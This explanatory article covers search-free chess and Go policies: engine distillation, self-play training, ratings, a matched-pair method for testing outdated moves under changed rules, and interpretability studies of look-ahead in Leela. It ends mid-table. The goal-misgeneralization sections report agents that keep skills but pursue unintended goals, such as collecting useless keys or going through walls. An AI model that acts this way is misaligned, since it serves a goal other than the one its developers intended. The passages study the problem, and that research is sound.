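# Search-free chess and Go policies when the position, the rules or the objective changes

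## What a search-free game policy learns from an engine

A search-free game policy is a neural network that picks a move in chess, Go or a similar board game from the current position alone, without exploring how the game might continue. The strongest game programs try out moves, the opponent's replies and the answers to those replies before choosing. A search-free policy learns the results of that exploration through training. It acquires preferences among moves, but not the calculation the searching program used to find them.

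### Engines, search and ratings

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, usually with an evaluation function and a tree search. The evaluation function scores a position. The search explores possible continuations, evaluates the positions where they end, and works backwards, assuming each side chooses its best move. Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, speeds up the search with alpha-beta pruning, which drops a branch once another is provably at least as good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second. Stockfish's evaluation function at the time was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, including material, pawn structure and king safety. Newer versions use a small neural network instead.

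AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in that paper, looked at only 80,000 positions per second and used a much larger network to choose them. The network has two outputs. The policy gives each move a probability, and the value estimates the expected result of the game. Researchers often call these the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their layers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess, and KataGo, a Go program, use the same design.

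Elo ratings measure how strong such programs are. A lead of D points predicts an average score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A 100-point lead therefore predicts a score of 64%, and a 400-point lead 91%. This applies only within one pool of players, so a rating of 2300 in a tournament among programs is not equivalent to 2300 on a chess website.

### Copying Stockfish

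One way to get a search-free policy is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower system, in this case a chess engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and extracted every distinct position, about 530 million. They had Stockfish 16 assess each position for 50 milliseconds, and then each legal move in each position for another 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion move scores, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on the resulting dataset, ChessBench.

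Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these into a win percentage with Lichess's formula, 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). A one-pawn lead becomes 59%, and a ten-pawn lead becomes 97.5%. They assigned 100% whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, regardless of how many moves it would take, which causes problems once a game is already won. They then divided the scale into 128 equal bins and trained the networks to predict the correct bin.

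They compared three training targets, and each yields a move in its own way:

- **Action value.** The network receives a position together with one legal move and predicts the win percentage after that move. To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and takes the move with the highest expected percentage.
- **State value.** The network receives only a position. The program makes each legal move on an internal board, has the network evaluate the position that results, and takes the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
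- **Best move**, or behavioural cloning. The network receives a position and gives a probability to each of the 1,968 moves that chess notation allows. The program plays the most probable legal one.

Trained on the same number of games, the action-value policy finished 492 Elo above behavioural cloning and the state-value policy 257 above it. Most of the action-value policy's lead over the state-value policy came from having more training data, since each position provides around thirty scored moves but only one score for the position itself. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three policies on the same 40 million data points, the action-value and state-value policies performed about equally, at 252 and 264 Elo above cloning. They suggest the likely reason cloning did worse in both comparisons is that its labels identify the best move but not how much better it is than the alternatives.

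None of the three labels contains a line of play. Stockfish searches many continuations in its 50 milliseconds, but the training data records only a percentage or a move. The networks still learned to generalize to new positions. The 270-million-parameter model solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had occurred in training. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their conclusion is about how well the outputs match on new positions and doesn't explain how the network computes them.

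### Learning from one's own search

AlphaZero had no outside engine to copy. It started from random parameters with nothing but the rules, and produced its training games by self-play, that is, by playing both sides. Before each move it ran a Monte Carlo tree search, a long series of simulated continuations from the current position. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the selection rule of KataGo, which is close to AlphaZero's. At every step the simulation follows the move with the largest value of

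V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where V is the average value found so far behind the move, P the probability that the policy gives it, and N the number of earlier simulations that went through it. A move that the policy rates highly gets early attention. If its consequences turn out badly, V falls and the visits go elsewhere.

The visit counts then become the lesson. Suppose a search makes 800 visits and 600 of them pass through castling. The training target for castling in that position is then 0.75, whatever probability the policy gave it beforehand. Silver and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

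(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network's value output v to predict z, the final result of the game (+1, 0 or −1). The middle term trains the policy to match its move probabilities p to π, the share of the search's visits that each move received. The last term discourages large parameters.

KataGo's training refines the target. Its search deliberately spends a few visits on unlikely moves in case one is good, and Wu subtracts those visits before training if the move proved bad, because otherwise the policy would learn to imitate the exploration. He also records only the turns on which KataGo ran a full search, of 600 and later 1,000 visits. With few visits a search seldom departs far from the policy's own suggestions, and then there is little for the policy to learn from it. (Wu varied the rules and the board size during training as well, which AlphaZero's training did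 not do.)

Such a network can play without search by choosing the move with the highest policy probability. It can also use the value output alone, by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move that leads to the best one. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) classes this second method as a search of depth one. Ruoss and colleagues count it as search-free, and the program does not in fact try out any of the opponent's replies.

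Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) combine the two routes in *Chessformer*. They trained new networks on stored self-play games from a Leela run that had searched 600 positions per move. In their early experiments, the new networks reached practically the same final strength whether a convolutional network (an older design that scans the board in small patches) or a transformer had guided the search in those games. They infer that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the network inside it. This fits the view that the policy is a compressed record of the search's final results.

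### How much strength survives without search

Ruoss and colleagues entered their networks in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela, with 400 games per pair. AlphaZero and Leela played both without search and with a search of 400 simulations per move. The tournament ratings are from 2024.

| Program | Policy alone | Scoring each legal move once | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | – | 2299 | – |
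| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with search should score about 98% against its own policy without search, and Leela should score about 96% against its own. The 270M transformer is rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, so its expected score against that version is 9%.

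The same transformer reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, when it played only humans, but 2299 when it played mostly other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations: humans resign lost games that programs play on, the two pools of players hardly mix, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The chess masters they recruited to study the games traced most of the losses against programs to a single tactical blunder in each game. One would expect this kind of error from a player with good judgment who does not check the next few moves.

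Later networks have narrowed the gap. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reached 2347 with its policy alone and 2385 with its value output, on a scale that fixes the 270M transformer at 2299. The 2026 network of Monroe and colleagues, which has 191 million parameters and better represents how squares relate to one another, reached 2374 with its policy and 2466 with its value output. These appear to be the highest search-free ratings on that scale so far. The 2466 rating is close to AlphaZero's 2470 with search, but AlphaZero did not play in the later tournament, so the two ratings are comparable only through their shared anchor, the 270M transformer.

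*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports different ratings from an independent test, in which many public networks each played 1,000 games against a Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. DeepMind's transformers were rated 2403, 2505 and 2584, with the 136M model highest, above the 270M one. Maia-3, which learned from human games, was rated 2271. Badanin warns that the scale is based on the engine's calibration, not on human ratings. Ratings are also imprecise when a network wins nearly every game against a single weaker opponent, so this result is only weak evidence that the 136M model is stronger than the 270M one.

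Search still makes a policy much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports one self-play network at 1,658 Elo on its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Most of that gain came from the first 10,000 searches, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Full engines are rated higher still, though on a different scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites list ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026.

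### Castling, and the reason for castling

In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the king's other side. The move captures nothing and seldom threatens anything. Players castle for later benefit, since it puts the king behind a row of pawns, away from the open centre, and brings the rook into play. A searching engine makes the same choice by calculating lines in which the king stays in the middle. Many of these end badly, so castling gets the better score.

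A search-free policy has only the end result of the engine's analysis, so saying that it prefers castling means only that it gives castling a high score in certain kinds of position. Masters who examined the 270M transformer's games identified such preferences from its play. It tended to avoid exposing its own king and often gave up material to expose the opponent's. They also found a game in which it strongly favoured a rook capture that Stockfish judged to be wrong. One move later, its own scores agreed with Stockfish. A search using the same network could have used that later evaluation when choosing the earlier move.

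A search-free policy can learn which features of the board go with a tactical idea. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position in which their network gives 37% probability to a pawn move that traps a white rook. When they remove the white pawn that makes the trap work, the probability drops below 5% and another move becomes the favourite. This is one hand-picked position, but it shows that a learned preference can change when the reason for it disappears, as long as that reason is visible on the board and of a kind that training covered.

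A rule change may not alter the policy's input. Suppose a player could also win by walking the king to one of the four central squares. Castling would then move the king away from the squares where it could win, and in many positions it would become an outdated move, meaning one that the policy still prefers although the reason it was good in training no longer holds. The ChessBench transformers receive a position as 77 symbols, which record the pieces, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. These symbols are the same under both rules, so the network's scores are too. For this and milder changes, the practical questions are which preferences persist, how to detect them, and how to correct them.

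A searching program can at least apply the new rule during search by scoring a line as a win when it reaches a position with a king on a central square. In AlphaZero's design this only partly helps, because the search still uses the old policy to choose which lines to visit and the old value network to evaluate every line that stops before the end of the game.

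## How to test whether a move has outlived its reason

A move has outlived its reason if it was good under the training conditions, the change removed the reason it was good, and the policy still prefers it. The reason is a fact about the game, whether or not the network represents it. If a king can now win by walking to the centre and the policy castles instead, it seems to be following its training, but one such move is weak evidence because search-free policies also make mistakes in ordinary chess.

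A tester can check these conditions in four steps.

### Step 1: Is the change in the input?

A change is visible if the network's input shows it and the training data included it. It is visible but untrained if the input shows it but no training example included it. It is invisible if the input is the same with and without it.

The ChessBench transformers offer an example of each. The loss of castling rights is visible, because the input records those rights and they vary throughout the training games. The variant Horde, in which White starts with 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing all the pawns, is visible but untrained. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a similar transformer, trained only on standard chess, on Horde. Repetition is invisible. A game is drawn when the same position occurs three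 times, but the 77 input symbols hold no record of earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues therefore use a program outside the network to check whether a move would complete a repetition and, if so, set its win percentage to 50. AlphaZero and Leela receive the game's history, so for them repetition is visible.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, similarly distinguish observable variables, which an agent can access directly when it makes a decision, from latent ones, which it cannot. They add that an agent can sometimes infer a latent variable from its effects, as a weather program might infer sunshine from temperature and rainfall. A hidden chess rule could also have observable effects, such as players bringing their kings out early. A policy can use these effects only if it learned in training what they indicate.

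The answer determines what the later steps can show. Under an invisible change, a policy that always plays its top-rated move will repeat the same move, so counting repetitions is pointless and only how much they harm the result is worth measuring. Under an untrained change, the output may shift, but the network hasn't been trained to shift it in the right direction.

### Step 2: Build matched pairs

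Each pair is two positions, or one position under two rules, that differ only in the change being tested. If the tester instead compared ordinary chess games with variant games, the positions would differ in many other ways, any of which could explain a worse move.

The method has a precedent in language research. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test items from ten datasets, usually to change the correct answer. Models that did well on the original items did markedly worse on the edited ones, in some cases by 25%. Monroe and Chalmers made the same kind of edit to a chess position when they removed the pawn that made a rook trap work.

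Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, because the test then becomes skewed towards that model's quirks. In chess this means fixing the list of pairs before running the policy on any of them. The list should also include positions where the old and new conditions call for different moves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such situations distinguishing, and describes training as risky when it consists almost entirely of non-distinguishing ones. If castling is still best under the new rule, a policy's choice to castle doesn't show whether it has adapted to that rule.

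A second set of pairs serves as a control, in which the edit should make no difference and any change in the output is noise. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela this way, with a search of 400 positions per evaluation and a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When they swapped the White and Black set-ups, which leaves an equivalent position, the evaluation moved by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases. When they rotated or reflected boards without pawns, where direction does not matter, it moved by that much in 20.2%. Boards without pawns are rare in master games, so the gap may reflect how much noisier a network can become on unusual material.

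### Step 3: Compare with a deep search and a retrained network

A deep search can identify the best move under the new conditions if it applies the new rules. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, for instance, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. A search guided by the old policy and value networks is an unreliable check because it inherits the biases being tested.

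Deep searches also make mistakes. Fluri and colleagues found a position from a master-level game in which Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. It is safer to use two engines, or one engine at increasing depths, and to drop the pairs on which the verdict keeps changing.

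The second comparison is with a network of the same design and size, trained for as long but under the new conditions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made this comparison in a small grid game. An agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so missed apples. An agent trained on 200-step episodes collected fewer shields and more apples. So this type of agent could learn the better behaviour, and the short training episodes caused the failure.

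If the retrained network plays the old move just as often, the move may still be good, or networks of this size may be unable to learn the alternative. Retraining a network takes a lot of compute, but retrained Leela networks already exist for piece odds.

### Step 4: Measure what the move costs

The loss in win probability is the win percentage of the best move under the new conditions minus that of the move the policy chose. It cannot be negative if the evaluations are right. As Lichess explains in describing its accuracy score, a move can reduce a player's winning chances but never increase them, because a position with a good move available was already good.

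Winning percentages are more useful here than centipawns. On the Lichess curve, losing a pawn lowers the percentage by 9 points in a level position but by only 1 point from a ten-pawn lead. Stockfish's documentation gives a steeper curve, according to the Lichess forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* On that curve, a one-pawn lead means roughly a 50% chance of winning and nearly a 50% chance of drawing. If a draw counts as half a win, the lead is worth about 75%, and losing the pawn lowers the percentage by 25 points instead of 9. A tester should therefore use one curve throughout. Lichess fitted its curve to ordinary games, so for a new winning condition the tester should fit a new curve to games played under that condition.

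The other common measures miss more:

- **Legality** misses outdated moves entirely, since castling remains legal after it has become pointless. The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues mostly kept to the rules on unfamiliar boards even where the quality of its moves fell.
- **Top-k agreement** is the share of moves that fall among an engine's k best. It depends heavily on how many moves there are. A shuffled starting position allows at most 20, so a top-ten match means little there, whereas in a puzzle only one move may work. It also counts a miss that costs half a point the same as one that loses the game.
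- **Elo** covers whole games, so a costly mistake in one type of position can disappear into the average. It also depends on whether opponents exploit the mistake. In Chess960 the same transformer kept its standard-chess rating against Lichess players but slipped down the ranking against weakened versions of Stockfish.

Value loss is also an imperfect measure, because errors in the search used to calculate it carry over into the result. When several moves count as certain wins, each has a value loss of zero, even if only one of them makes progress.

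### Four things that look like an outdated move

The most common alternative explanation for a policy's errors is general confusion, meaning that the policy may play worse everywhere on an unfamiliar board. Its errors are then spread over many different moves and also appear in the control pairs. If the policy is instead repeating an outdated move, its errors concentrate on that move.

Missing information can produce the same repeated mistake without any change in the game. The ChessBench transformers don't receive the game history, so they may allow a draw by repetition even under the rules they trained on. If the rules change but the input doesn't show it, the repeated move may well be outdated, but the repetition isn't evidence of how firmly the preference is fixed in the network. Training the network with the missing fact added to its input would show whether the policy can use it.

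A tester who counts only agreement with an engine can wrongly conclude that a move has outlived its reason when it is tied for best. When Ruoss and colleagues recorded Stockfish's best move, they picked arbitrarily among tied moves. A policy that repeats one of three equally good moves has made no mistake, and its measured loss is close to zero.

A wrong assumption about the opponent is harder to detect. Both Stockfish's labels and self-play train a policy to face an opponent that replies well. Against a beginner, a queen exchange that leads to a safe draw may waste a good chance to win. A deep search will still rate the exchange as sound, because it is also based on strong replies. The tester therefore needs to compare results with and without the exchange against the kind of opponent the policy will actually face.

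### Wrong goal or lost ability

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail in new conditions. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a different objective from the intended one.

Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and lost points at each sphere. Its input included those losses, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour.

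An experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to testing for an outdated move. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

This distinction affects which repairs work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of what its actions lead to. A better model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent's measure of success is wrong, it can make matters worse because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. By the same logic, more search would help a chess policy that fails for lack of capability, but with a value network trained for the old game, it might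 only make the system better at winning that game.

A bad move alone doesn't establish either failure. A policy may castle at the wrong moment because it handles the new position badly, because it has kept its preference for castling, or because it would have made that mistake anyway. Shah and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They provisionally count an agent as capable if it can become good at the task with little further training compared with learning from scratch. Friedl and colleagues more strictly require the agent to act optimally for the other goal, which a search-free chess policy could do only approximately.

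The term also needs care when the rules change. A policy that learned to win by checkmate and ignores a new way of winning is still doing what its training rewarded. Its goal is wrong only if it was meant to win under whatever rules apply. Games that all end under one rule can't distinguish the goal of winning by that rule from the goal of winning under any rules. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, and prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues the unintended goal in other environments.

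AlphaZero-style networks need a separate test for each output, because the policy and the value estimate can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of a level. The agent's value estimate was highest next to the wall, with or without the coin. But when they made the wall permeable, its policy kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 trials.

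### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chess policy receives one extra input symbol that states the winning rule. In training, the symbol always meant "checkmate only". The testers now switch it to a rule under which a king on a central square also wins. They run a deep search under each rule and collect positions, from separate games, in which castling was best under the old rule and clearly worse under the new one.

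The policy castled in 120 of these pairs under the old setting. After the switch, it still castles in 100 of those 120, while a network retrained under the new rule castles in 8. Repeating the move lowers win probability by an average of 12 points, compared with 3 for the policy's ordinary errors.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% ranges are roughly 76–89% for the old policy and 3–13% for the retrained one. The result supports the claim that the old policy has kept a harmful preference that a similar network can learn to avoid. The gap between 12 points and 3 is weaker evidence, because the testers chose positions in which castling had become bad. A fairer baseline would be the retrained network's average loss on the same 120 positions. The 20 pairs in which the old policy stopped castling don't show that it partly understood the rule, because an unfamiliar symbol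 might change its choice as often in the control pairs.

The policy would produce the 100 repetitions if it acted as if to protect its king, if it acted as if only checkmate could win, or if it merely associated a certain arrangement of king and rook with castling. The testers therefore cannot infer a goal from the repetitions alone. To distinguish the first explanation from the third, they would need positions in which castling endangers the king. A policy that protects its king should not castle there, while one that reacts to the arrangement should castle anyway.

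The retrained network doesn't show what the old policy can do either, since it is a different network. To find out, the testers could briefly fine-tune the old policy on games under the new rule. If it learned to play them well with far less training than a new network needs, it would count as capable in Shah and colleagues' provisional sense. The testers could then diagnose goal misgeneralization, provided the policy's original behaviour also fitted some other goal. That diagnosis would describe only behaviour, since their definition doesn't require the network to contain a representation of a goal.

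## Whether the network looks ahead in a single pass

A search-free policy may only associate kinds of position with kinds of move, or it may also work out some of a move's consequences during the single pass that turns a position into move probabilities. Researchers call the second ability learned look-ahead. This matters when the game changes, because a policy that works out consequences could in principle stop choosing a move once its consequences change, without further training. Since 2024, several studies have examined the internals of Leela's policy network for signs of look-ahead.

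### Traces of the follow-up move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates them, partly by passing information between squares. The final probability of a move depends on the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the activations for the squares of later moves would also contain information about those moves.

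The test positions had to be ones that simple pattern matching would get wrong. Out of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, only those were kept in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, while the large network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

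The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a copy with one piece added, removed or moved so that the solution no longer worked. They then copied the activations of one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run and let the network finish. If this made the solution less probable, the network's choice had depended on information stored at that square. To avoid alterations with an obvious effect, they used ones that changed the large network's preference but barely changed the tiny network's.

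Patching the landing square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Attention heads pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passes it from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the information that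 left the follow-up square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. So the network seems to use what the rook would attack from h4 before the rook is there.

A probe, a small classifier trained here to predict the follow-up move from the network's activations, was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters. The probe alone shows only that the activations contain this information, but the patching results show that the network uses it.

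The evidence is good for the positions Jenner and colleagues chose, but those positions are not typical. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also kept only puzzles that the network solved, and followed only one line of play in each.

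### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the player's third and fourth moves in a line. Patching the third move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could detect the fourth move, but with low accuracy. How much a later move mattered depended heavily on which moves in the line landed on the same square. It also depended on whether the line ended in checkmate. The layer-12 head mattered more when it did, and a different head mattered more when it did not.

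Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other.

Cruz concedes that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook's access to h4 as a single pattern, which patching h4 would disrupt just as it would disrupt a calculation. Some tactics may also need little calculation. A comment under the forum post *watch a chess transformer think*, which examines Maia-3 layer by layer, reports that the network's score for a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) roughly equals the sum of its scores for the two threats. This observation is informal, but it suggests that a network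 could handle a new combination by adding up familiar parts.

### Tracing a move through BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole computation behind a move in BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. They trained simpler stand-ins for each layer's components. Each stand-in has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. They labelled many features, such as "opponent's knight" or "squares an enemy rook defends", by looking at the positions that activate them most. They then switched features off one at a time and recorded how the probability of a move changed and which later features changed. They call the most influential features and the links between them a reasoning pathway.

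Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 supports the queen and the black rook does not defend h7. Both facts appear in the pathway. When Lin and colleagues strongly suppressed the features that carry the bishop's control to h7, the mating move fell to 0.7%. When they instead copied the "enemy rook defends this square" feature onto h7, it fell to 9.3%.

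White's pawn on g2 has no bearing on the mate. Yet when they removed it, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%, and switching off only the feature that registers the pawn had nearly the same effect. They attribute this to the network overestimating the need to defend. In a matched-pair test, this edit belongs among the controls, since the mate is the best move with or without the pawn. In Monroe and Chalmers's trapped-rook example, by contrast, removing a pawn changed the network's choice for a good reason. A policy's response to an edit is therefore weak evidence that it has tracked the reason for a move.

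Lin and colleagues also traced BT4's computation on a mate in two with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4. Features for a rook attack on h4 were active while the network chose the sacrifice, and other features carried this information back to g6. This supports the earlier finding with a different method and a different Leela network. Across many positions, the network's two top-ranked moves shared only 7% of their most influential features on average, which suggests that BT4 assesses candidate moves largely in parallel.

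They measured BT4's accuracy without search on Lichess mating puzzles, using 20,000 puzzles of each length except the last, for which they had 5,000:

| Puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 70.7% |

A mate in five takes nine half-moves, so 70.7% is impressive for a single pass per move. The decline is consistent with look-ahead that weakens with distance, which Cruz also found using probes. It is equally consistent with pattern matching if the patterns behind longer mates are rarer and harder to recognise.

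The evidence from these pathways is also limited, since it comes from one network and a handful of worked examples. The stand-in layers reproduce the originals imperfectly, especially the attention components in the middle of the network. Some feature descriptions are imprecise. For example, the feature for an enemy queen's mating threats matched its description in 67% of the cases checked and was active in only 10% of the cases the description covers.

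### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network may calculate a move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read move preferences from every layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. For each layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the activations to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities, which produced a playable policy at each depth. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the policy was rated 993 Elo after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the end.

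Until about layer 12, the network's ranking of moves had little in common with its final ranking. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers favoured first queen moves and then captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. Only the final output favoured the correct knight sacrifice.

In other puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the solution first but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, alongside 23,601 that the network solved. Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. With fifteen layers, one could rank the right move first by luck, but 63.4% of the forgotten solutions were still ranked first just before the network's last component, and patching and probing found much the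 same evidence of look-ahead as in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations after layer 13 in a direction that makes the policy put less weight on the opponent's threats. The policy then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. By their percentages, a little under half of those 519 were puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than release suppressed solutions. It probably also pushes the policy towards sharp moves in general, which are often right in puzzles.

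They also checked whether training favoured the safe move. When they ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the solution. The network seems instead to have carried over a preference that is sensible in most games. This happened under ordinary rules, in positions where the network could work out the better move. An old preference could also outweigh a correct calculation when the rules change.

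### Quiet positions, long plans and new rules

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles with a forced win, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Many positions have no forced line. The benefits of castling, for example, may come twenty moves later and depend on many possible replies, whereas the probes can decode a forced line only up to seven half-moves ahead.

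Search-free policies can still play some quiet positions very well. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, at least a rook behind by Stockfish's count, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Their network assigns 92.8% probability to the only move that holds the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as won for the other side. The network also finds each white move of Nigel Short's king march against Jan Timman. But it chose those moves one position at a time and could have done so without representing the king's destination. Both cases are hand-picked, and neither includes a test of what the network computed.

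A look-ahead routine may also have the old rules built into it. In the network Jenner and colleagues studied, the input for each square marks the other squares that some piece could reach from there in one move of ordinary chess, and a final filter sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. Monroe and Chalmers found that attention heads specialised in one piece's movement keep their pattern even when no such piece is left on the board. If knights were allowed to move differently, the knight heads would probably still attend along the old knight moves.

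How much look-ahead can help therefore depends on what changes. If ordinary pieces are arranged in an unfamiliar way, the network could still trace moves correctly. If the winning condition changes, the network could follow the right line and still misjudge the position at the end of it, particularly because some parts of the network respond specifically to checkmate. If the input doesn't show the change, even a network that looked ahead perfectly would calculate moves for the old game.

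No study appears to have repeated these probes under changed rules or on starting positions outside the training data. The altered positions used in patching differ from real ones by a single piece and follow the ordinary rules. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, all of which play standard chess. Cruz lists unfamiliar positions and slightly modified rules as future work.

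Such a study would need a network whose input includes the rule, and positions where the winning follow-up depends on that rule. Researchers could then check whether the activations on the follow-up's square change with the rule, and separately whether the chosen move changes. The second check is necessary because, as in the forgotten puzzles, a network can represent the right continuation and still play a different move.

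## Finishing a won chess game without search

Even under standard rules, search-free policies sometimes draw or lose games that an ordinary club player would win. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the ChessBench paper, describes two faults in its transformers that lead to this. In a clearly winning position, many moves have the same training label, so the network has little basis for choosing among them. The input also leaves out the game's earlier positions, so the network can allow a draw by repetition.

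### Where the scale runs out

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns, and labelling the position 100% discards that number. The Lichess formula converts all other scores to win percentages, and its curve flattens as the advantage grows. Each of the 128 bins is 0.78 percentage points wide.

The top bin begins at 127/128, or 99.22%. At that point the odds of winning are 127 to 1, and the formula gives

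centipawns = ln(127) / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316

An advantage of a little over thirteen pawns has the same label as a mate in one. In a level position, a single bin covers only about 8.5 centipawns.

| Stockfish's assessment | Win percentage | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50.0 | 65th |
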